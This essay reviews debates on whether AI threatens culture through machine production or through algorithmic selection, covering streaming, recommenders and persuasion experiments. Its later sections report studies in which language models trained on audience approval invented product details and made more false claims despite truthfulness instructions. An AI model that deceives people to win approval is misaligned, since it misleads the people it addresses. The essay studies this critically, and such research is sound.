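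When asked for concrete cases, Kulveit suggested that people might give their resources to AIs as humanity's successors, plug themselves into machines that keep them happy, or accept more and more limits on their freedom in the name of preventing harm. One commenter agreed that many people would use their resources badly but saw no special crisis in this, because even a cautious owner whom no AI had misled might achieve far less than the resources allowed. All of Kulveit's cases involve persuading people, and another commenter argued that the threat therefore requires "superpersuasion", which AI would probably acquire late. Kulveit replied that the philosopher William MacAskill is not superhumanly persuasive, yet he helped to assemble a set of ideas for which many people changed careers and gave away money. If so, machines would need less persuasive ability than the commenter assumed, but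 machine production also looks less special, because a human has already had this kind of influence.

### Sahoo's three displacements

Sahoo builds on the same evolutionary argument but distinguishes three ways in which AI systems could displace people. In production displacement, machine-made stories, images and music are cheaper than human work and better suited to each person's tastes, so human makers lose income and reach. In selection displacement, algorithms decide which ideas and styles reach people, who still consume culture but have little say in what spreads. In participation displacement, AI companions, therapists, mentors and debating partners replace the people with whom someone talks, argues and works out what to value. Sahoo considers this third kind the most profound.

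Participation displacement is the best candidate for a new kind of threat. A recommender can choose whose post a person reads, but it cannot reply to that person. A chatbot generates its replies during the conversation, for one person, so this kind of displacement requires machine production. It also removes an option that older critics could usually assume people had. However uniform radio became, listeners could switch it off and talk to someone who had heard it differently.

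Sahoo also attributes the process to the speed at which machines produce and test variants, to training data that over-represents some languages and groups, and to the use of machine output in training later models. The skewed training data affects Indigenous communities in particular, because a model trained mostly on English-language internet text represents their languages and oral traditions poorly. Sahoo classes this as selection displacement, but the problem starts with what the model can produce. Even a perfectly fair recommender could not promote a story in a language that the model writes badly. The three categories are useful, but Sahoo's own example shows how easy it is to confuse production with selection.

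Sahoo's evidence is weakest where the argument most needs it, on social media, which Sahoo calls the nearest precedent. Sahoo writes that recommendation algorithms have radicalised political discourse, shifted elections and eroded trust within a decade, but the works cited for this date from 2014, too early to have measured most of what happened in that decade. Even if the claim is right, it is about algorithms selecting posts that people wrote. Sahoo first says the decisive difference is that AI can replace people, while earlier technologies only mediated between them, but later says that language models and AI companions work by "the same mechanisms but at greater depth and speed". If the later statement is true, the difference is one of degree.

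A commenter on Kulveit's post argued that its reasoning should also apply to social media, which already spreads ideas without needing the believers to be sane or powerful. Either social media threatens human existence, the argument predicts too much harm, or AI differs in some relevant way. The commenter thought it most plausible that neither social media nor AI would be catastrophic, and put the chance of a catastrophic version at perhaps 10%, provided that people have trustworthy AI advisers. But the commenter also listed a possible difference that would favor Kulveit's argument, which is that "for now you need someone to generate" what social media spreads.

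This difference is real but smaller than it looks, because social media already has plenty of ordinary outrage and plenty of people willing to write almost anything, including material that does them no good. Machine production would matter most for messages that no one is willing to write or keep repeating, such as an ideology whose believers have died or a con that would take years of conversation with each victim.

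### Consumers with money

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that culture has until now had to keep people alive and economically productive, and that this constraint will disappear once AI makes human labour unnecessary. But he does not accept that people will therefore lose control of culture. He argues that if people keep most of the wealth, they will still account for most of the demand for culture, even if machines produce most of it. An ideology of human extinction might no longer need people to produce it, but it would still need customers, and people have a strong instinct to survive.

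Davidson adds that people can learn from one another. People whom AI systems exploit will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose culture that helps them flourish will do well, and others will copy them. Even a culture that AI systems share among themselves would face this pressure, because people prefer to deal with systems that are good for them. Han and colleagues describe a related process in which people's choices among AI systems shape how those systems evolve. Davidson doesn't consider the argument conclusive. It depends on people keeping their wealth and legal rights, and Davidson agrees that very anti-human cultures could develop if people lost both.

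Kulveit replied beneath the essay, in *Also very rough response*, that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely determines what people want, so that "culture is what the consumers are made of". Whoever produces most of the culture will therefore shape what people spend their money on. Kulveit's example was a group of anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan, that influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter. Their owners have almost no money, but Kulveit thought they affected the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. In the later post Kulveit made the same point about political power, since culture also shapes how people vote: "If the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle."

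Kulveit's reply exposes a gap in Davidson's argument, since wealth protects people's goals only if nothing else has already changed them. But in Kulveit's example, people run the accounts and a platform decides who sees them. The example shows that a poor writer can influence a rich reader, which was true before machines could write. The general claim is also old. Most of it was available in 1944, when Adorno and Horkheimer argued that the culture industry shaped the wants it claimed to satisfy.

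Davidson replied that people will own the AI systems that make culture, and so will still control what shapes their preferences. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf asked why, in that case, people already produce clickbait. Companies would compete to make the most effective clickbait whether or not their shareholders liked the result. This seems right, and it shows that "people will own the machines" is too vague to be reassuring. A shareholder's control over a content company gives no control to the person watching its videos, although that was equally true of newspapers and film studios.

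A comment about Voltaire in the same discussion comes closer to a new argument. The commenter suggested that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, although his opinions threatened it, because no writer who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. AI would make wit plentiful, which the commenter found reassuring. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of machine-made culture and their opponents paid for the rest, both sides' work might be about as engaging as anything can be, and people could then choose the side they preferred.

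The same reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. If machines can easily produce wit, a court no longer has to tolerate a hostile writer to get it, because it can have witty flattery made to order. Critics have often reached powerful people by being better company than the flatterers, and machine production could take that advantage away. This prediction rests on talent no longer being scarce or attached to people with opinions of their own, not just on volume. The commenter's more hopeful version depends on selection, because people can choose the 1% only if something shows it to them.

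Davidson tried to make the strongest opposing case and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and people gain an advantage by giving more control to systems that do not quite serve them. They adopt beliefs that make this seem reasonable and treat warnings as insults. Davidson still thought such a large change unlikely, partly because cultures often change when an older generation dies, and people in this future would live much longer. One reply was that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose contact with the people who make culture. By that reasoning, almost everyone would lose influence, at any age, once machines make culture.

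In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as if societies would put up no serious opposition. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects different political systems to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. The criticism is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence policy and public opinion, but they say little about what happens when opponents organise too.

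The writers' strike partly supports Jedlička, because it shows that people who make culture can resist machines before being replaced by them. But a strike works by withholding labour, and studios bargained because they still needed scripts from people. The better machines write, the less writers gain by striking. Boycotts, laws and votes don't have this weakness because they don't depend on studios needing writers.

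## The case that machine production only strengthens selection

While Hollywood's writers were on strike in 2023, Netflix advertised a job for AI experts that paid $900,000. Konicz cites the advertisement in *AI and The Culture Industry* and compares the contract that ended the strike to the rules of late medieval craft guilds, which tried in vain to keep out competition. On this view, the writers' real problem was the studios, and AI only gave the studios a cheaper way to get what they already wanted. Others reach a similar conclusion from the limits of human attention, from how large models work, or from what Spotify did with human musicians. Each of these arguments could hold even if the others failed.

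### Makers who were already replaceable

Konicz, writing in 2024, describes the culture industry as a producer of endless variations on the surface of reality. A game may have new monsters and a film a new planet, but both show audiences the society they already live in. Generative models are good at this kind of variation. The linguist Noam Chomsky had objected in *The New York Times* that such models match patterns without explaining or criticising anything. Konicz agrees but thinks the objection doesn't apply to the culture industry, because companies never wanted the people they hired to explain or criticise.

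One of Konicz's examples is a 3D artist at a mobile-games company with ten employees. After the company adopted the image generator Midjourney, characters that used to take several weeks took two or three days, and the artist's job became correcting them. Konicz also claims that nothing new can come out of such systems, which is hard to maintain about machines in general after AlphaGo. But the argument doesn't depend on this claim, because a company that wants sameness could use an inventive machine to produce it.

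Bruschi and Medeiros (2024), in *A obra de arte na era de sua repetitividade algorítmica* ("The work of art in the age of its algorithmic repetitiveness"), argue that the creative industries already followed the logic of the machine, which made their workers as replaceable as any others. People used to say that machines would replace only repetitive work, and Bruschi and Medeiros conclude from the replacement of illustrators that commercial illustration was repetitive all along, not that machines have outgrown repetition. They find every feature of generative AI's logic in the literary critic Fredric Jameson's account of postmodern culture, which he wrote without such technology in mind, and suggest that AI may only be an extreme acceleration of what critics have described since the 1980s.

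Whether a machine can do a job depends on the machine as well as the job, so its success doesn't prove that the job was mechanical. If it did, all work would turn out to have been mechanical once machines could do it.

Kullick and Petry (2025), in *From Adorno to 50 Cent*, offer evidence about the music itself. They begin with how Spotify pays. About 70% of its revenue goes to rights holders, divided according to their share of plays, and a play counts only after 30 seconds. Labels and musicians therefore want songs that get onto large playlists and that nobody skips. To see whether this has made music more alike, Kullick and Petry compared 50 hip-hop and R&B hits from 2002 with the 50 songs on Spotify's RapCaviar playlist in 2022. For the lyrics, they counted the words in each song, treated the counts as a vector and calculated the similarity of each pair of songs:

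similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two songs' vectors. A score of 0 means the songs share no words, and a score of 1 means they use the same words in the same proportions. The average score rose from 0.112 in 2002 to 0.179 in 2022. In the 2022 list, 45 of the 50 songs used or imitated the sounds of the Roland TR-808 drum machine, and 44 had audible vocal effects. The average song length fell from 4 minutes 19 seconds to 3 minutes 3 seconds.

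The comparison is flawed because the earlier list consists of chart hits and includes R&B singers such as Brandy, while RapCaviar is a rap playlist. Kullick and Petry themselves say that Spotify curates its playlists to avoid disruptions. The lists would probably differ even if no musician had changed anything, so the figures cannot separate what musicians made from what editors picked. They do support the narrower point that a genre's most prominent songs can sound very much alike even when people write them.

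Kullick and Petry mention AI only near the end, as the next step in assembling songs from ready-made parts. Earlier, they describe LANDR, an online service where a producer can search for musical fragments by mood, such as "dark" or "dreamy", and lease them. Searching for a dreamy guitar loop is close to typing "dreamy guitar" into a generator. *Music, Art, Machine Learning, and Standardization*, an article in the journal *Leonardo*, also builds on Adorno and Horkheimer and treats machine learning as a force for stylistic sameness and the concentration of economic power.

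The large companies' behaviour fits an explanation based on ownership, in which their objection to machine production depends on who owns the machines. Campos Valverde and Kaye (2026), in *A safe responsible and profitable ecosystem of music*, observe that Universal Music Group has condemned technology that might "flood the market" with AI recordings while investing billions in technology that seems to do much the same.

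But Konicz doesn't consistently treat the human maker as a mere function. The same essay argues that commercial culture always had a social subtext because wage earners made it. The monsters in a horror game, for instance, raise questions about the conditions that produced them, including working conditions in the games industry. With machine-made monsters, Konicz writes, there is "nothing left to decipher", and companies will remove people partly because they are potentially subversive. If so, the same owners tolerated this subtext while they needed human makers, and its loss is an effect of machine production.

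Konicz probably overstates the loss. A model trained on human horror stories may reproduce the fears in them, and somebody still chooses which monsters to keep. But there is no longer an employee who might have put a particular grievance into a particular monster.

Berry (2025), in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, works in the same critical tradition but rejects the idea that AI merely continues earlier developments. Walter Benjamin, a critic associated with the Frankfurt School, argued that mechanical reproduction weakened the "aura" of an original work. Berry argues that generative systems go further by producing works that never had an original moment of human creation. He calls this change from reproducing culture to generating it a "qualitative break", and compares it to Marx's distinction between two stages of capitalism. Owners coordinate work that craftsmen already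 do in their own way in the first stage, and reorganise the work itself in the second. Songwriting as Adorno described it in 1941, when songs were handmade but promoted industrially, would belong to the first stage.

The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't settle the dispute in Berry's favour. Marx expected capital to pass from the first stage to the second, so the break could be new in songwriting and still fit an old theory. A generated song may have no original, but it still depends on people because the model learned from their recordings. The ownership argument doesn't explain the timing, however, since the companies already had reasons to want fewer troublesome songwriters in 1941 and kept hiring them.

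### More songs than anyone can play

By 2024 Spotify had about 100 million songs. Kullick and Petry cite figures from the data company Chartmetric showing that 86% of the artists on the service had fewer than ten listeners a month. Across all streaming services, only 1.3% of songs reached 100,000 plays in a year. If another ten million songs arrive and nobody plays them, it is difficult to see what would change for listeners. Herbert Simon identified attention as the scarce resource in 1971, and a later group of researchers applied similar reasoning to generative AI.

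In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) responded to fears that AI would flood the internet with falsehoods. They argued that a larger supply spreads misinformation further only if there is too little of it now or if people want more than they can find. Neither seemed true to them. Misinformation was already cheap, plentiful and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it, and a small group who went looking for it consumed most of it. Conspiracy theories were easy to find online in every country but more popular in more corrupt ones, which suggests that demand explained the difference in popularity.

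They gave similar answers to the fear that AI would make falsehoods more convincing. Photoshop had been available for decades, yet fact-checkers still struggled mostly with crude tricks such as real pictures taken out of context. AI could also make reliable news more appealing. Because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, the gain in appeal for misinformation would have to be 20 to 100 times larger than the gain for reliable news before AI favored misinformation overall. Messages tailored to each person still had to reach that person, and AI did not make this cheaper.

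Two of the three returned to the subject after the 2024 elections. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that the predicted effects of generative AI had not occurred and that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, had mattered far more. They call reaching people and holding their attention the "main bottleneck". Even messages that do both tend to have little effect. Spending on the 2024 election cycle in the United States exceeded $15 billion, but an earlier analysis of 40 field experiments had estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choice of candidate at zero.

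Simon and Altay also report evidence that complicates their case. AI-generated material might have more influence on subjects about which little else is available. In experiments, conversations with language models have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and their worries about HPV vaccination. The model in the conspiracy study did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and Simon and Altay take this as a sign that much of the persuasion comes from accurate evidence. They add that the participants were paid, and that reaching voters through chatbots still cost more than ordinary campaigning. In a 2024 survey they cite, only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. That figure supports their case less as more people use AI this way, and they themselves expect trust in these systems to grow.

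Elections are also an unusual test, because many voters form party loyalties early in life and have only a few candidates to choose from. Hardly anyone is as loyal to a particular kind of piano music for studying, so evidence that votes are difficult to change is weaker evidence about taste. An experiment that ends on election day could also miss a slow change in what people enjoy.

The argument from attention predicts total listening time well. If people have only so many hours to listen, machines cannot make them listen for many more. But the argument doesn't predict whose music will fill those hours, and when the total is fixed, each added hour of machine-made music replaces an hour of something else. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that a machine-made track replaces a human one only when a playlist or search result puts it in front of somebody. For recorded songs, then, selection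 still mostly determines whose music people hear, and machine production mainly changes the price of the alternatives.

Unheard music can do some harm, though, because streaming services pay for plays whether or not a person was listening. Berry describes schemes in which software generates endless variations of background music and fake accounts play them around the clock. He cites an estimate that as many as 10% of all streams in 2021 may have come from this kind of artificial listening. Since Spotify divides its revenue by share of plays, every undetected fake play leaves less for everyone else. But fake accounts can play human recordings too, so the fraud depends more on fake listeners than on machine-made music.

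Conversation is a harder case for the argument. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them, because it was still speculative. By 2025, relationships between people and AI were one of the six main concerns that Simon and Altay examined, all of which they consider overblown. Still, their two conditions for when supply matters, scarcity and unmet demand, seem to apply here. False stories were already plentiful online in 2022, but people had few places to get patient replies about their own particular problems at any hour.

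A chatbot's reply also doesn't have to compete for its reader the way a post does, because the reader has asked a question and is waiting for the answer. Companies still compete to get people to open their apps, so scarce attention limits how many chatbots anyone uses. But it puts much less of a limit on what a chatbot can tell its users.

### Pointing to a work and generating one

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article in *Science* by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, compares large models to markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, and a government office compresses people's circumstances into the categories on a form. People rely on both because nobody could handle all the detail. The article treats a large model as doing something similar with the text and images people have produced, which raises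 the question of whether the machine is a new author at all.

If so, asking a model for a sad song in the style of the 1970s is more like searching a library than hiring a songwriter. People made everything in the library, and the model determines which parts reach the user and in what combination. Generation would then resemble selection from a human archive, and the older complaints about editors and algorithms would apply with little change. Critics could still ask whose work the archive includes, whose it favours and who makes money from it.

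One can see AI as a cultural technology without considering it less important. In *AI as Entertainment*, Kommers and Holtzman (2026) also propose thinking of generative AI as culture rather than intelligence, yet they expect it to transform how people create, share and understand culture. They complain that the field has a common language for debating how AI might automate or assist intellectual work, but no comparable language for its effects on culture.

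Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, supply the best reply to the library comparison, though they don't direct it at Farrell and colleagues. They contrast a language model with an index, such as the one at the back of a book, a library's card catalogue or a search engine. Each entry in an index leads the reader to a document that has an author and comes from somewhere. A language model breaks its training texts into fragments, often shorter than a word, and learns which fragments are likely to follow which. When it answers a question, it draws on patterns blended from the whole collection, so the reader never sees the documents behind the answer.

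Qadri and colleagues call this loss *structural* because it follows from the mechanism, unlike *contingent* effects, which depend on what people decide to do. The printing press's ability to make thousands of identical copies was structural, while the division of the Catholic Church was contingent because it also needed translations into everyday languages and princes who would protect the reformers. Adding a search step to a language model reduces the loss but does not remove it, because the system rewrites the passages it finds as one fluent answer. A claim from a scientific journal and a claim from a chat forum can therefore come out in the same prose.

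They also compare models with encyclopedias, whose editors compress a subject and leave things out too. But an encyclopedia editor has a name, and readers can dispute the editor's choices. A model's answer tends to reflect whatever was common in its training data, adjusted by later training. Readers don't see which views were rare or which ones the developers filtered out, so they may mistake the answer for a consensus that nobody reached.

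This argument is about looking things up, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to songs. Musicians and their lawyers care where a melody came from, even though most people who play background music don't want to look up its sources. The British rapper Central Cee's "Doja", which Kullick and Petry found on the 2022 playlist, uses a melody from Eve and Gwen Stefani's "Let Me Blow Ya Mind". A listener can recognise the melody and go back to the older record, and its owners can ask for payment. A generated melody may draw just as much on earlier songs without anyone being able to say which ones.

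Human songwriters who have heard thousands of songs couldn't list everything that influenced a new one either, but they become new sources, whom other people can credit, question or sue. Qadri and colleagues also admit that the boundary between structural and contingent is open to dispute. Some of the obscurity may come from companies' decisions not to publish their training data or pay for research into how their models work, and they could change those decisions.

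Farrell and colleagues are right that the models depend on what people have made, but that doesn't make generating a song a form of selection. An editor chooses among existing songs, while a generated song did not exist until someone asked for it. If choosing among all possible combinations of old material counts as selection, then a novelist is only selecting words from the dictionary, and the term no longer distinguishes writers from editors. Selection and generation also have different effects on the people whose work is in the archive. A recommender that favours an obscure singer sends listeners to her, while a model trained on her recordings can give them something like her style without leading them to her.

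### Perfect Fit Content without the musician

Liz Pelly's reporting on Spotify's Perfect Fit Content programme supports the sceptics. The production companies that supplied it were already making stock music of the kind that plays under commercials and documentaries, and the programme gave them a new outlet. According to KQED's programme on her work, the musicians rarely got a share of the royalties and got no credit if a track became popular. Pelly said listeners could not form an attachment to the artist because the artist did not exist. She also pointed out that people had listened to music in the background long before streaming, including on commercial radio.

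Prospect's *Streams kill dreams* (2025), a review of Pelly's book *Mood Machine*, connects this with how Spotify began. The founders first planned an advertising technology company and chose music because they needed something to attract traffic. Pelly argues that they ended up selling music "more as a utility than an art form". The jazz bassist and composer Luke Stewart told her that streaming encourages people to think of jazz as something to play while drinking coffee. These developments did not depend on machines being able to make music.

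When the music press reported in 2017 that Spotify's playlists were full of fake artists, the company told *Billboard* that it had never created fake artists and put them on playlists. It said that it licensed all its music from rights holders and paid royalties on every track on its playlists. These statements could all be true of the arrangement that Pelly later described, since other companies made the recordings. Spotify was denying that it had produced the music, but Pelly's more serious accusation is that it gave priority to cheaper tracks when selecting music.

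A single supplier could also produce a great deal of music. Smithee (2025), in *Ghost Artists and the Rise of Perfect Fit Content on Streaming*, reports the case of Johan Röhr, a Swedish composer whom the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* identified as the person behind nearly 650 artist names. His 2,700 or so compositions had more than 15 billion streams, more than Britney Spears or Abba. (The article appeared in Chartmetric's magazine, and "Alan Smithee" is the name Hollywood directors traditionally used when they disowned a film.) Smithee also looked at 100 tracks from Peaceful Retreat, a Spotify playlist of calming music. The artist profiles for 85 of them had no biography, no links and no sign of activity outside streaming. A blank profile doesn't prove that a track belonged to the programme, but it shows that such a playlist has little need for recognisable musicians.

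Seaton (2025), in *The fall of art and the rise of slop*, says that Perfect Fit Content often uses AI. If that were true of the years Pelly investigated, the programme would be a poor test of what companies did without AI. But Seaton gives no source, and the people Pelly interviewed were musicians who had made the recordings themselves. The way they worked did resemble how people now generate songs with AI, since Smithee describes composers creating tracks to "specific prompts".

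Replacing these composers with a generator would change little for most listeners, who didn't know their names anyway. It might not even change how other musicians respond. Fans made piano tutorials and sheet music for "Tallis One", which appeared under the name Samuel Lindon, identified by Smithee as a pseudonym of the Swedish producer Figge Boström. A human bassist covered "Dust on the Wind", by the AI-generated band The Velvet Sundown. Fred Rocha, a Portuguese web developer and music student, even wrote fictional biographies for some of the ghost artists so that they would have a home.

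A musician who makes stock music can ask for a higher fee, fall ill or find better work. Perfect Fit Content weakened musicians' position by making them interchangeable, but Spotify's suppliers still had to pay enough for somebody to take the job. Generators remove that minimum. For a company that was already paying very little, this is a difference of degree, which fits the sceptics' view that machine production continues what the company had started.

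Removing the musician also removes someone others could find. *Dagens Nyheter* was able to discover that hundreds of credited artists were Röhr. The American royalty organisations BMI and ASCAP list Boström as writer and producer of the tracks credited to the other artists on his label. The false names hid these musicians, but an investigator could still identify them. With a generated track, a reporter may be able to trace the person who ordered it and the company whose model produced it, but neither could say whose playing the piano part came from.

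## The case that production and selection are merging into one process

Facebook and Instagram have so far mostly shown people posts that other people made. In January 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors, "Today our apps feel like algorithms that recommend content" (transcript of Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2026). He said that soon an AI that understands each user would show them content or even generate it for them. Meta was also merging language models with the systems that rank its feeds.

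If one system both makes videos and ranks them, data about what people watch would shape the videos themselves as well as their place in the feed. It would then be harder to say whether AI threatens culture by replacing the people who make it or by giving more power to whoever selects it.

### How the loop works

A music app for students could compose its own piano pieces, play them to a student, measure what the student does and adjust what it generates next. If the student skipped a piece after 40 seconds, just as a cymbal came in, an ordinary recommender could play that track less often to this student or to similar listeners, but it could not remove the cymbal.

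A system that composes music as well as selecting it can leave the cymbal out of the student's next piece. It can do this by changing the generator's instructions, which affects one listener, or by retraining the generator, which may make cymbals rarer in everyone's music. One skip is poor evidence, since the student may have skipped because the phone rang, so the system needs many skips.

This loop has older, slower versions. Film studios hold test screenings, newspapers try out headlines, and the songwriters Adorno described copied whatever the companies promoted. In each case, a person had to interpret the audience's reaction and decide what to change, which took time and gave that person a chance to refuse. When software makes the adjustment, the main decision left to people is what to measure.

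Engineers use the term "generative recommender" for two kinds of system. Many generate only the identification number of an item already in the catalogue, which is still selection. The other kind would merge production with selection by making the item itself. One example is GeneRec, a design that Wenjie Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which an "AI editor" alters existing items and an "AI creator" makes new ones, both guided by users' requests and clicks.

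A platform can also generate text that only its recommender uses. In *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026) used a language model to write hotel reviews that matched the ratings real travellers had left on TripAdvisor. They then trained recommenders on the generated reviews, on the travellers' reviews, or on no reviews. Generated reviews were better than none, but the recommenders trained on human reviews predicted ratings best, even when tested on generated text. Giving the generated reviews an encouraging or critical tone narrowed the gap. A platform can therefore generate reviews where it lacks them, but human reviews still lead to better predictions.

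Advertising is probably where production and selection are closest to merging commercially. Meta reported that its video-generation tools for advertisers had reached an annual revenue rate of $10 billion by the end of 2025, about 4% of its advertising revenue. The company already measures which advertisements people click, so it has most of what it needs to rewrite advertisements automatically using that data.

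### The best of a billion

A simple model helps to show why rewriting might matter more than abundance. Give each item a single score for appeal, and assume that the recommender can always find the highest. If appeal follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the expected score of the best of N items is:

best(N) = μ + σ × m(N)

Here μ is the average appeal, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how much items vary), and m(N) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of N items typically beats the average. For large N, m(N) grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N). The table gives the result for the bell curve and for a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme items are rare but can be far more extreme.

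| Number of items | Best item if appeal is normal (standard deviations above average) | Best item if appeal is heavy-tailed (same units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 155 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 1,560 |

If quality follows a bell curve, multiplying the number of items by a million improves the best one by less than three standard deviations. On a streaming service with 100 million songs, the best song is already about 5.7 standard deviations above average, and having ten times as many songs would add only about 0.4. This fits the sceptics' view that adding many more songs changes little for listeners.

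A generator that learns from feedback can raise the average instead. If μ rises by one standard deviation, the best of 1,000 items goes from 3.2 to 4.2, which would otherwise take about 50,000 items. Smaller improvements can add up over repeated rounds. Suppose a system makes 1,000 items, finds the best, and retrains so that the average of the next batch moves a tenth of the way towards it. If the items stay as varied as before, the best item in the tenth batch will be about 6.2 standard deviations above the original average. That is slightly better than the best of a billion items made without learning, and the system has made only 10,000.

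The condition about variety matters because a model that copies its own successes may produce increasingly similar items. This would reduce σ and therefore the gain from each further round. The winner of a batch may also owe its score partly to luck, and then the system learns less from it than the arithmetic implies.

The heavy-tailed column uses a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an item's appeal exceeds x is x⁻³ for any x above 1. The best of N items then scores about 1.35 × N^(1/3), so a thousand times more items makes the best one ten times better. Raising the average by one standard deviation would barely change a score of 155, so learning would have to multiply every item's appeal to match the effect of volume. Doubling every item's appeal, for example, would raise the best score as much as producing eight times as many items.

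It is hard to know which column is closer to the truth. Plays on streaming services are extremely unequal, but they don't directly measure appeal, because a song that does well gets onto more playlists and then gets even more plays. Separating a song's appeal from the effect of exposure requires experiments that change the ranking but not the songs.

With either distribution, somebody has to find the best item. Showing each of a billion items to 100 people takes 100 billion viewings. Meta, with more than 3.5 billion daily users, would need fewer than 30 viewings from each user, while an app with half a million users would need 200,000 from each. The benefits of volume therefore go mainly to companies that already control what a very large audience sees, unless software can predict people's reactions well enough to replace the viewings.

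### Training a writer on applause

Two groups of researchers have used software this way. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. A model drafted two versions of a text from a real product description, candidate's biography or news article. Another language model played twenty people with different written personalities, who each said which version they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority chose. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the reasons people gave.

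The trained models beat their untrained versions by modest margins. With the variant method, Qwen's posts won about 57.5% of contests, where 50% would be a tie, and Llama's election statements won about 55%. El and Zou also used a language model to check the texts for problems such as false claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. They counted five kinds of problem in each model's texts, and the rate went up in nine of the ten cases. The largest rise was in Qwen's posts, where the share with false claims went from 1.7% to 4.8%.

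This happened although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the model was asked to sell a protective case for a Garmin watch. Before training, its pitch did not mention the material. After training, it praised the case's soft and flexible silicone, although the product description had not mentioned silicone. The training required only an audience that preferred the longer pitch. The selection pressure was also mild, since the better of two random drafts is typically only 0.56 standard deviations above average.

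The result is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. Most of the problems were rare to begin with, and false claims in Llama's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of personalities. Misleading sales pitches and populism increased again, but false claims in election statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real people preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, which is good evidence that the simulated audience resembled a human one for shopping, but El and Zou did not run the same check for elections or social media. They also point out that real users can penalise invented facts they recognise, as a buyer holding a leather watch case would.

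*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, also published in *Science*) reports a much larger study with real people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

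One method resembled the simple model of picking the best of N items. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. On open models, whose weights anyone can download, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points. It made a small Llama model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

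The gain was only 0.6 points on the leading companies' own models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from (a smaller σ in the formula).

They also tried to improve the generator by retraining open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.3 points, which could have been chance. The result counts against the simple model's conclusion that improving the generator is better than choosing among its drafts. Other training did make a large difference, however. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

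Hackenburg and colleagues tested the retrained writer and the reward model separately and together, and found no significant evidence that one changed the effect of the other. Participants saw a single chatbot, but one model drafted the replies and another picked among them, and the researchers could measure what each contributed. This is a problem for the strongest version of the merger argument, which holds that production and selection can no longer be told apart. The merger makes the two jobs hard for an outsider to distinguish, but someone with access to the system can still do so, at least when separate models do them.

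Using the reward model to choose among drafts also lowered the share of accurate claims in the open models' replies by 2.2 percentage points. The most effective of eight prompting strategies told the chatbot to present plenty of facts and evidence. With that prompt, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% with other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were more likely a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. El and Zou's invented silicone may have a similar explanation, since adding details to a pitch gives more chances for one to be false.

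Hackenburg and colleagues expected that AI might overtake even the best human persuaders, because it can produce relevant information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it has overtaken them. But participants in the 2025 experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot.

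### Sora and Vibes

Feeds made up entirely of AI-generated video tested whether people would choose to watch it. On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 alongside the Sora app, where people could put themselves into short generated videos and scroll through those made by others. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to capture the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that goes to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. The app topped Apple's App Store and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

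*Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, became "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and scrolled for three hours one Saturday. Sora was much worse at keeping its users. Its downloads fell from more than three million in November 2025 to about 1.1 million in February 2026, according to Appfigures data cited by IBTimes UK. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the app grew to about a million users and then dropped to about 500,000.

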